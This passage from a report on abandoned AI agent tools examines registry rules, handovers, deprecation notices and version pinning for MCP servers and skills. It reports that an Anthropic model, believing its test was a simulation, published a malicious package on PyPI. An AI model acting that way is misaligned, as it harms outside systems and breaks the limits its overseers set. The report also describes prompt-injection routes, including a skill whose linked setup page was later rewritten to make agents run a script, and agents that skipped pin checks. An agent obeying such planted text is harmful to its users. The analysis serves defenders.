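As of 9 March 2026, the two marketplaces that link to GitHub together had 122,909 listings, compared with 18,412 on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues compare Skills.sh with the Go programming language's module system, which also has no separate login for publishers. But Go's system keeps copies of the code it distributes, while Skills.sh fetches the files from GitHub for each installation.

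Hosting removes the risk from a vacant link, but a stolen login is still a risk. Because ClawHub relies on GitHub accounts, someone who got into Ines's GitHub account could publish a new version of her calendar skill on ClawHub. Hosting also doesn't stop malicious publishers who use their own accounts, and ClawHub has had many of them.

For remote servers, the equivalent rule is never to reassign an address. mctx, a small company that hosts tool servers, gives each one an address under mctx's domain. Its *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period* bars anyone else from ever claiming a deleted server's address and makes the original owner wait seven days to reuse it. The company reasons that subscribers have the address saved in their settings, so a new holder could impersonate the old server, as AgreeTo's attacker did. The rule takes a host almost no effort while it stays in business, but it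 can't protect servers whose publishers use their own domains.

### How the official MCP registry checks names

The official MCP registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher can use their GitHub username by logging in with GitHub, or their domain by adding a DNS record or placing a file on its website.

The choice is hard to reverse. The software company StackOne recommends a domain-based name for anything commercial, because the name then belongs to the company rather than to the engineer who published the server. An engineer who used a personal account and then left would take the name with them. StackOne also says that a domain-based name restricts which remote address a server can use, but according to the registry's own page on remote servers, the registry does not check the address, so the rule may have changed.

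For organisations on GitHub, the registry now lets only owners publish under the organisation's name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite a colleague's server. The change reduces the number of forgotten people who could do damage, but it could leave a server with nobody able to publish. Nesbitt describes "corporate orphans", projects left behind when a company disbands the team and the last administrators leave, often with nobody still there who knows that the company owns the project.

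A second check connects the listing to the code. When a server comes as a container image, for example, the image must carry a label with the server's name, so that publishers can't list somebody else's image as their own. In May 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) recorded a flaw in this check. If the service that stored the image did not respond properly, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. A logged-in publisher could have listed an image they did not control under their own name, but could not have altered the image or used another publisher's name. The flaw received a severity score of 3.5 out of 10. Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed the flaw. For other types of package, the registry already rejected a listing when it could not complete the check.

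These checks establish who controls an account or domain when the publisher logs in. The registry's authentication guide doesn't describe any later check, or any comparison of the person logging in with whoever published the earlier versions. A stranger who acquired Ines's lapsed domain would therefore look like Ines to the registry. GitHub's retirement of repository names wouldn't protect names based on GitHub accounts either, because the registry ties these to the account, not to a repository.

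Publishers who use domain-based publishing also have to manage their keys. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a key that Ines once shared with a colleague would keep working until she deleted the matching record. The guide advises publishers to remove old records, but those who have stopped paying attention won't see this advice.

### Passing a project to somebody else

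Sometimes people want to take over a project but no owner is available to transfer it. PyPI handles requests for such names under its PEP 541 policy, and npm has a dispute policy. According to Nesbitt, a successor must get the original maintainer's consent or go through a dispute that can last months, and nobody clearly has standing to start one. Nesbitt writes that both registries' processes "routinely take longer than forking and renaming would" (copying the code and publishing it under a new name), but gives no figures on how many requests succeed.

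The delay protects users, because an attacker who wanted a neglected name would have to wait months and make a case to the registry's staff. But these processes apply only when the owner is missing or objects. The owners of event-stream and XZ Utils agreed to share control, so no registry had a decision to make. A rule aimed at those cases would also have to slow down voluntary handovers, for example by telling users about a new publisher before that publisher's first release, and most of the people it inconvenienced would be honest.

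Agent registries that build the owner's identity into the name have less need for a dispute process. A volunteer who wanted to continue Ines's calendar server could list a copy in the official MCP registry under their own name the same day. But existing users would stay with the old server unless somebody told them about the new one. On PyPI, a successful transfer sends the new owner's releases to everyone who accepts updates, whether or not they know about the change. That is better for users who need a repair but worse for those who would not have trusted the successor.

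On marketplaces, control over who takes over a listing again depends on who hosts the files. ClawHub holds both the name and the files, so its staff could decide whether a successor gets the name and leave the old version in place meanwhile. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory can't make that decision because their listings follow whatever is at the GitHub location. Their users would get a friend's version if Ines gave her repository to a friend, or a stranger's version if a stranger claimed the location after she had gone. The marketplace can't tell from the link which of these happened. mctx avoids the problem by not allowing transfers, but this also prevents an honest successor from keeping the users connected.

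Mens and Decan recommend community package maintenance organisations, groups of volunteers who adopt and maintain abandoned packages. Handing a package to such a group is arguably safer, because members who know one another's work can share publishing rights and are harder to deceive than one tired maintainer. The package also isn't abandoned again when one volunteer leaves. Mens and Decan don't measure this benefit, since they don't compare the security of adopted packages with that of others. A successful group would also become an attractive target, because one compromised member could reach many packages.

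Unlike people who adopt a package, those who adopt a remote tool server would have to pay for the machine, and they might inherit the tokens that let the server act in its users' accounts. Ines's users agreed to let Ines read their calendars, not a new maintainer. It would be safer to delete the stored tokens and ask everyone to connect again, although some users would never return. There seems to be no volunteer organisation for tool servers or skills yet, and recruiting for one may be hard because each tool has so few users.

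### Telling users that maintenance has ended

The simplest rule in this area, that departing owners should announce their departure, has the best evidence. Miller and colleagues compared packages whose owners had posted an explicit notice with packages abandoned without one. They used the same sample of active projects that depended on an abandoned package and recorded how long each project took to remove it.

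Their method, Cox regression, estimates how a factor changes the rate at which something happens among those to whom it has not happened yet. Written for this study, the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × 1.58ⁿ × (effects of the project's own characteristics).

Here h(t) is the rate at which projects that still have the package remove it at time *t*, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, and *n* is 1 if the owner left a notice and 0 if not. The project's characteristics included its age, size, activity, number of maintainers and how it updated other dependencies. With these held constant, a notice multiplied the removal rate by 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.98.

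A notice raises the total share of projects that remove a package by less than 1.58 might suggest. Suppose that by some date 15% of projects have removed a package whose updates stopped without a notice, so 85% still have it. With a notice, the share that still has it would be 0.85 raised to the power 1.58, or about 77%, so 23% would have removed it. The ends of the confidence interval give 19% and 28%, so most projects would still have the package under any of these estimates.

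The study doesn't prove that the notices caused the difference. The model adjusts for the projects that used a package but not for the package itself. Owners may be more likely to post a notice when a good replacement exists, and a replacement makes removal easier. The study also counts time from the notice for packages that have one, but from the last commit for quiet packages, when users had no reason to suspect anything. Part of the measured advantage is therefore the time users take to realize that a package has gone quiet. Miller and colleagues did rule out one problem by removing packages that later became active again, and the results stayed consistent.

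Owners rarely leave such a notice through the registry. Mens and Decan cite research on npm in which 3.7% of packages had at least one deprecated release, and 31% of those had no replacement release. That implies that owners had deprecated a release without providing a replacement in only about 1.1% of packages (0.037 × 0.31), far below any published estimate of abandonment. Some owners can't leave a notice because they have died, and Nesbitt points out that neither the registry nor the repository has a way to record a maintainer's death.

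Attackers can also learn from a notice that nobody is watching the project. PyPI's "archived" status reduces that danger by blocking new releases until someone reverses it. Archiving may therefore be the best last step available to Ines for her Python package, even if only some of her users see the status.

The official MCP registry has a similar set of labels. According to a description in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode, a publisher can mark one or all versions of a server as active, deprecated or deleted, with a message of up to 500 characters. Ines could use the message to name a successor, but it may not reach users. According to Model Context Protocol, host programs should use marketplaces that copy the official registry instead of reading it directly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* only recommends that these marketplaces keep each server's status up to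 date. The host program would then have to show the message, including to people who connected months ago and have no reason to look at the listing again.

Ines could reach users of a remote server more directly by putting a notice in the text the server sends to agents, which a package author can't do unless users install a new release. But the model might not pass the notice on, as happened with npm's deprecation notice in one session that Glow Labs reviewed. Hosts also have good reason to distrust a server message telling users to switch tools, since the attacker who copied Paperclip steered agents away from the real package in much the same way. Miller and colleagues left open where a notice works best and what it should contain, and nobody seems to have tested either for agents.

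### Delisting and reviewed directories

A stronger measure is to remove the listing, which the official MCP registry does sparingly. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't function. They leave up servers that are buggy or have security flaws, and they advise users of the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". An abandoned server with a known flaw can therefore stay listed as long as it runs.

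The maintainers could use the rule on servers that don't function to remove many abandoned ones, but they seem to apply it rarely. More than a third of the local servers in Afsar's sample failed to start, yet Bharti found that hardly any names had left the active list. The maintainers describe the registry as a community project with limited capacity for moderation.

When a server is removed from the Model Context Protocol registry, its status changes to "deleted", but its details normally remain available to anyone who queries the registry. According to the registry's FAQ, publishers cannot currently unpublish a server. Investigators can use the remaining record to see what the entry pointed to, but each marketplace decides for itself whether to drop a deleted server, and an agent that already has the server in its settings keeps using it either way.

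Large companies run smaller directories with stricter conditions. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains that publishers who want to appear in GitHub's MCP registry must first list their server in the official one, then email GitHub to ask for inclusion. Somebody presumably reviews each request, but a single review was not enough to protect AgreeTo's users after its developer had gone.

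Anthropic's rules address that situation more directly. The Software Directory Policy that Anthropic applies to tool servers, skills and plugins commits the company to reviewing software after it is listed as well as before. Several of its conditions would be hard for an absent developer to keep meeting:

- Developers must maintain their software and deal with problems "within reasonable timeframes".
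- They must verify that they own or control every address and domain their software connects to, though a plugin may also use any connector that Anthropic has approved.
- They must provide verified contact details for security concerns.
- Local tool servers must use reasonably current versions of the packages they depend on.

If Ines's server were in this directory, she would be in breach if she didn't respond to a reported problem, and Anthropic could remove the listing without deciding whether the server was abandoned or finished. The condition on domains covers a weakness in the official registry, but how much it protects users depends on how often Anthropic checks, and the policy doesn't set an interval. A developer who verified a domain in January and lost it in June would be in breach from June, but users would remain at risk until somebody noticed. The policy also doesn't specify what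 happens to people who connected a tool before its removal.

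## Controls on what changes after a tool is installed

Registry rules govern who can publish under a name, but they do little for people who installed Ines's calendar tool last year, because whoever controls her accounts today may still be able to send them something new. Users can protect themselves with controls that keep a tool as it was when they accepted it, or that hold up a change until somebody has looked at it. Programmers have used such controls on packages for years, but most of these controls assume that a tool arrives as a file.

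### What works for packages, and at what cost

A lockfile pins every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. The malicious code in the event-stream attack sat in another package, flatmap-stream, so a project that pinned only event-stream could still have received it. A lockfile can also record a fingerprint alongside each version number. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents do. It would have exposed the file that the attacker swapped into ctx under an old version number.

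Pinning also delays repairs, because a pinned project does not receive the security fixes that a version range would bring in automatically. The loss is smaller with an abandoned package, since its owner no longer releases fixes. The pin then blocks only releases by a successor, who may be honest, and fixes to the active packages that the abandoned one depends on. However, few users know which of their packages are abandoned, and they have no reason to check while a pinned package still works.

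A pin is useful only if nobody can change what it refers to. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* describes the software company's audit of its own repositories after a 2026 attack campaign against more than 170 packages. Nearly every repository used tags to refer to the ready-made steps in its automated builds. A tag is a label, such as "v4", that the step's owner can move to different code. Anyone who took over the owner's account could move the tag, and the next build would run the new code. A reference to a commit can't be redirected this way, because a commit's identifier is computed from its contents.

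Package registries dealt with a similar problem by making versions immutable, so that nobody can replace one after publication. Kraishan lists this among the lessons that package ecosystems "learned expensively" from attacks that kept a name and changed what it referred to. But a stranger can still publish a new version, as the attackers did with event-stream, node-ipc, Mastra and axios, so immutability protects few users except those who have pinned a version.

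Provenance is most useful when a stranger controls the publishing account but not the source repository, as in the Mastra case. But a stranger who controls the repository can produce valid provenance for malicious code. Packages abandoned years ago also usually have no earlier provenance records to compare a new release with.

Some installers can also refuse any release younger than a set age, in the hope that someone else will find any malicious code first. Past attacks give a rough idea of how well this works. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of axios and probably those of node-ipc and Mastra. Even a one-week wait would have let in the malicious versions of ctx and event-stream, which stayed online for more than a week.

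*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a newer case. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test whose isolation had failed. The model had wrongly identified its environment as a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected all 15.

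Waiting before installing a new release works because scanning companies now check new releases quickly, and it helps less where nobody checks them. An attacker who expects the delay can also add the harmful code later, as happened with flatmap-stream, which was harmless when event-stream first added it. Waiting also delays fixes. A team could exempt security fixes, but it would need to rely on public advisories to identify them, since an attacker can describe any release as a fix.

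### Applying them to the three forms of delivery

The value of each control depends on how the tool reaches its user:

| Control | Files copied once | Files fetched again from a link | Live remote service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pin with a fingerprint | The copy is already fixed; the fingerprint helps at the next installation | Works, if the program compares the files it receives with the fingerprint | Can cover the address and the text of the tool list, but not the code that runs |
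| Immutable releases | Let the user install the same version again | Keep a stranger from replacing an old version | There is no release to freeze |
| Provenance | Lost if the copy keeps no record of its source | Shows which repository and process built the release | Cannot show what is running now |
| Waiting period | Applies at the next installation | Gives others time to find a malicious release | A change takes effect at the next call |

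Controls on later changes help most with files fetched from a link, provided that the program fetching them enforces the controls. In August 2026, Red Hat (2026) reported that plugin updates in Claude Code had neither a version pin nor a content fingerprint. Reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was on the repository's main branch at that moment. The user's agreement to one installation then covered every command, script and tool server the plugin led to. Marketplaces can pin a plugin to a commit they have reviewed, but the agent has to enforce the pin.

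### Servers that change under the same name

Remote servers have the weakest protection, and Kraishan measured how much they change. The August 2026 census of the official MCP registry included 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry records for it: the description, the packages and the remote addresses. Just over half of the servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of them. The most common changes were these, and one server can appear in several rows:

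| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if every identifier stays the same while the meaning or the destination changes. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had at least one silent change. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because any rewording of the description counts as silent, so a corrected typo is in the same class as a new host. It also leaves out servers with a single version, which could not show a change. Servers with a silent change make up about 17% of all 21,643 servers in the registry.

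The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more. Only servers with a remote address could have moved, and many have none. If 35.9% of the 8,900 servers declare a remote address, the same share as in the registry's version records, then about one in nine of the servers with an address changed host.

Among the servers that changed at all, the median time from publication to the first change was less than a day. This suggests that many publishers correct their entry right after posting it. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but that goes too far, because somebody who installs the server a month after publication reviews the later version.

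Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious scanner finding. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, which would make frequent changes an easily checked warning sign. But the comparison doesn't adjust for server size, and larger servers have more findings anyway.

None of these figures covers the tools, because the registry's format has no field for tool definitions. This is less serious for a local server, because its definitions are part of a package and change only when the user gets another release. A remote server sends its tool list live, so Ines's successor could rewrite the list without changing the registry entry.

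The record also does not show whether a change of address is a move or a theft. If Ines moves her server to a cheaper host and publishes a new version of her entry with the new address, she leaves the same record as a stranger who stole her login to capture her users' traffic. A stranger who acquired the old address, as in the AgreeTo case, would leave no record, so the 370 moves are not an upper limit on takeovers.

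### How often to check a server again

A review of a server goes out of date if the server later changes. Bharti used 89 days of saved registry copies to work out how quickly this happens and which servers a security scanner should recheck. Descriptions were fairly stable, with only 3.3% of servers changing theirs within 30 days and 6.9% within 89 days.

In Bharti's test, a scanner that saved effort by re-checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Counting servers that joined the registry later, it would have caught about 10%. Bharti ranked the servers on one part of the record and checked the ranking against the rest.

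Past changes were a good predictor of future ones, since a server that had changed its description was 4.8 times as likely to do so again. But only 5% of servers had ever changed theirs, so the ranking could not order the other 95%. New servers changed the most, and they had no history to rank them by.

Bharti advises scanners to re-check a server as soon as the fingerprint of its description changes, and to check the whole registry at regular intervals. Re-checking after changes would have meant about 39 checks a day in July 2026, and checking all 19,000 servers weekly would mean about 2,700 a day. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about $24 to have a language model compare 2,887 skills with their repositories. At the same price per item, each weekly round would cost about $160.

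Bharti owns a commercial scanner, mcpindex.ai, and stands to gain from the advice to scan continuously. But the analysis behind that advice uses data that Bharti has published, so others can check it. The paper also reports the scanner's mistakes. Of the 18,543 verdicts it was displaying in July, 747 (4%) concerned descriptions that publishers had since replaced. About half of those were wrong from the start, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry.

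The larger limit is that the fingerprint covers the registry description, which is at most 100 characters, and not the descriptions that a model reads. Those are in the live tool list, which Bharti did not observe. A scanner that followed the advice exactly could still miss the takeover of a remote server.

A familiar name doesn't prove that a tool is unchanged or still under the same control. In the same data, 764 names vanished from the registry's list and came back during the 89 days, some more than once. The description was different in 12 of the 778 returns. Most of these returns were probably glitches in the data, and a stranger would have needed control of the same GitHub account or domain to reuse a name. But the registry copies don't show who controlled each name before and after.

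### Skills that stay as they were copied

Copied skills have the opposite problem, because only about a fifth of copies adopt a later edit to their source. Seddik, who traced 2.19 million occasions on which a GitHub repository acquired a skill, compares this with research on ordinary code, where 47% to 84% of copied files adopted security fixes from upstream. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a typical edit. Still, maintainers can't rely on a fix reaching the people who copied a skill.

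This also protects them. If a stranger took over Ines's repository and planted an instruction in her skill, roughly four in five existing copies would never receive it, provided their owners behaved as they had before. Those copies would also miss the fix if Ines corrected a dangerous mistake. Copying a skill amounts to pinning it without recording its version or source.

A new copy of a skill takes whatever its source contains that day. One skill in Seddik's data reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies. A small number of repositories supplied nearly all copies, and many people copy whole catalogs at once, so a stranger would gain more by taking over a widely copied catalog than the original author's repository. GitHub stars don't identify these sources. In a test on later data, reviewing the 100 repositories that Seddik's model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9%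 of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most starred. There would usually be time for this review, because a new skill takes weeks to reach most of the repositories that end up with it.

A fixed copy may also depend on things that can change. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 22% relied on an outside service, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills. Few declared a version for themselves or for what they used. Names are a poor substitute for versions, because 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other. Most of the packages came in through another skill, so a user who read only the first skill would not have seen them.

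Jia and colleagues recommend that developers keep a lockfile-like record of the version and source repository of everything a skill reuses. Seddik's advice to distribute versioned references would work well with this. Users would keep the stability of a copy and could find out that a newer version exists. Neither proposal can pin the version of an outside service, and services are the most common of the three kinds of dependency.

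### A reviewed skill with a link that changed

In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated the risk of such a dependency by publishing a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill sent the agent to an outside page for setup instructions instead of including them. AIR controlled that page, which at first led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, all rated the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR rewrote the page to tell agents to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

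AIR had also made the skill look trustworthy by getting it accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and advertising it on Instagram. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. AIR has since written that it "seized control" of those agents, which overstates what it did, since it collected email addresses.

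The evidence for how the attack worked is stronger than the evidence for how far it reached. Pinning the skill to a fixed version would have made no difference, because its files never changed. A neglected skill can become exposed in the same way by accident. If Ines's skill refers agents to a setup page on her website and the domain lapses, whoever registers it next can write the instructions. They would not need to get anything past a scanner, because the marketplace accepted the skill while Ines still controlled the page.

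The Hacker News points out that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch content from outside links, because the content can change after somebody has vetted the skill. A warning is a modest response to this flaw. Authors could put the setup instructions in the skill's own folder, where a pin would cover them. The instructions would then go out of date if the author left, but they would still be the ones the author wrote.

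### Pins that the agents did not check

AIR's other disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, concerned plugins that a marketplace had reviewed and pinned to a particular commit. It reported the same mistake in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but didn't verify that the files it ended up with belonged to that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore have got different code installed while the agent reported that it had honoured the pin. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex updated plugins by default, so an installed plugin could have changed without any action by the user.

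A stranger who takes over an abandoned project gains control of its repository, and a pin is supposed to prevent them from using that control against existing users. The flaw was in the agents, not in pinning itself. A fingerprint protects users only if a program recomputes it from the files received and stops if the two fingerprints differ.

According to Trent, AIR told the vendors in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot's client when AIR went public. Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to another product. Anyone who kept using Gemini CLI was therefore running an abandoned agent with a published flaw and no prospect of a fix.

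AIR argues that marketplaces can't solve this problem and that users have to update their agents. This seems right, since the agent fetches the files. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace product were not affected. Because it sells protection, it has a commercial interest in its estimate that the flaw exposed millions of agents.

The same report cites an earlier AIR investigation, SkillJacking, in which 925 skills already in use were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The wording doesn't make clear whether AIR took the skills over as a test or caught strangers doing so, or whether the owners had abandoned the repositories. If strangers did take over neglected repositories, this would be the confirmed case of such an attack that other public reports lack. The figures are AIR's own, and its account of the 26,000 agents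 is a reason to treat them with caution.

### Asking the user again

Kraishan wants users to consent again when a server moves to a different host. The registry would treat the move as a breaking release that existing users must accept before it applies to them, and would publish machine-readable differences between versions.

A common worry about such prompts is that people will click through them. Kraishan's data suggest that prompts about hosts would be too rare for that. The census found 441 moves among 21,643 servers. If the average server had been listed for three months, which is plausible given how fast the registry was growing, that is

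441 ÷ (21,643 × 0.25 years) ≈ 0.08 moves per server per year.

Someone with ten servers would see a little under one prompt a year. Prompts about registry descriptions would come about once every three months, based on Bharti's finding that 3.3% of descriptions change each month. Prompts about tool definitions could be much more frequent. Kraishan found about 16 tools per repository where the scanner could recover any, so the same person might have 160 definitions installed. Nobody has measured how often live tool definitions change.

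Even a rare prompt helps only if the user can answer it well. Most users who were told that the calendar server had moved to a new address could not tell whether Ines had changed her hosting company, and if she had abandoned the tool, she wouldn't answer if they asked. Refusing the change is a sensible default for an abandoned tool, since an absent owner has no ordinary reason to move a server. For an actively maintained tool, the same default would break a service that works. A company could send the question to an administrator who has time to look into it. An agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask, so it would have to stop using the tool or carry on without consent.

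The prompt appears when the host changes, so it would also miss a takeover that needs no new entry, in which a stranger acquires the old address and keeps the same host. Comparing tool definitions would help if the stranger rewrote them, but not if the stranger planted text in an error message, which worked better in Li and Gao's tests. To notice a new owner at an old address, the program would have to check something that doesn't transfer with the address, such as a secret key that the original owner kept elsewhere. Kraishan's proposal doesn't include such a check.

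A program could also ask the user to approve a tool again after a period of disuse instead of after a change. Claude Code already has a list of plugins that the user hasn't used recently. If it disconnected them until the user approved them again, a stranger who had acquired a forgotten server's address would receive nothing in the meantime, even if they had kept the old name, host and descriptions. The main drawback is that people who use a tool once a year would have to approve it each time.
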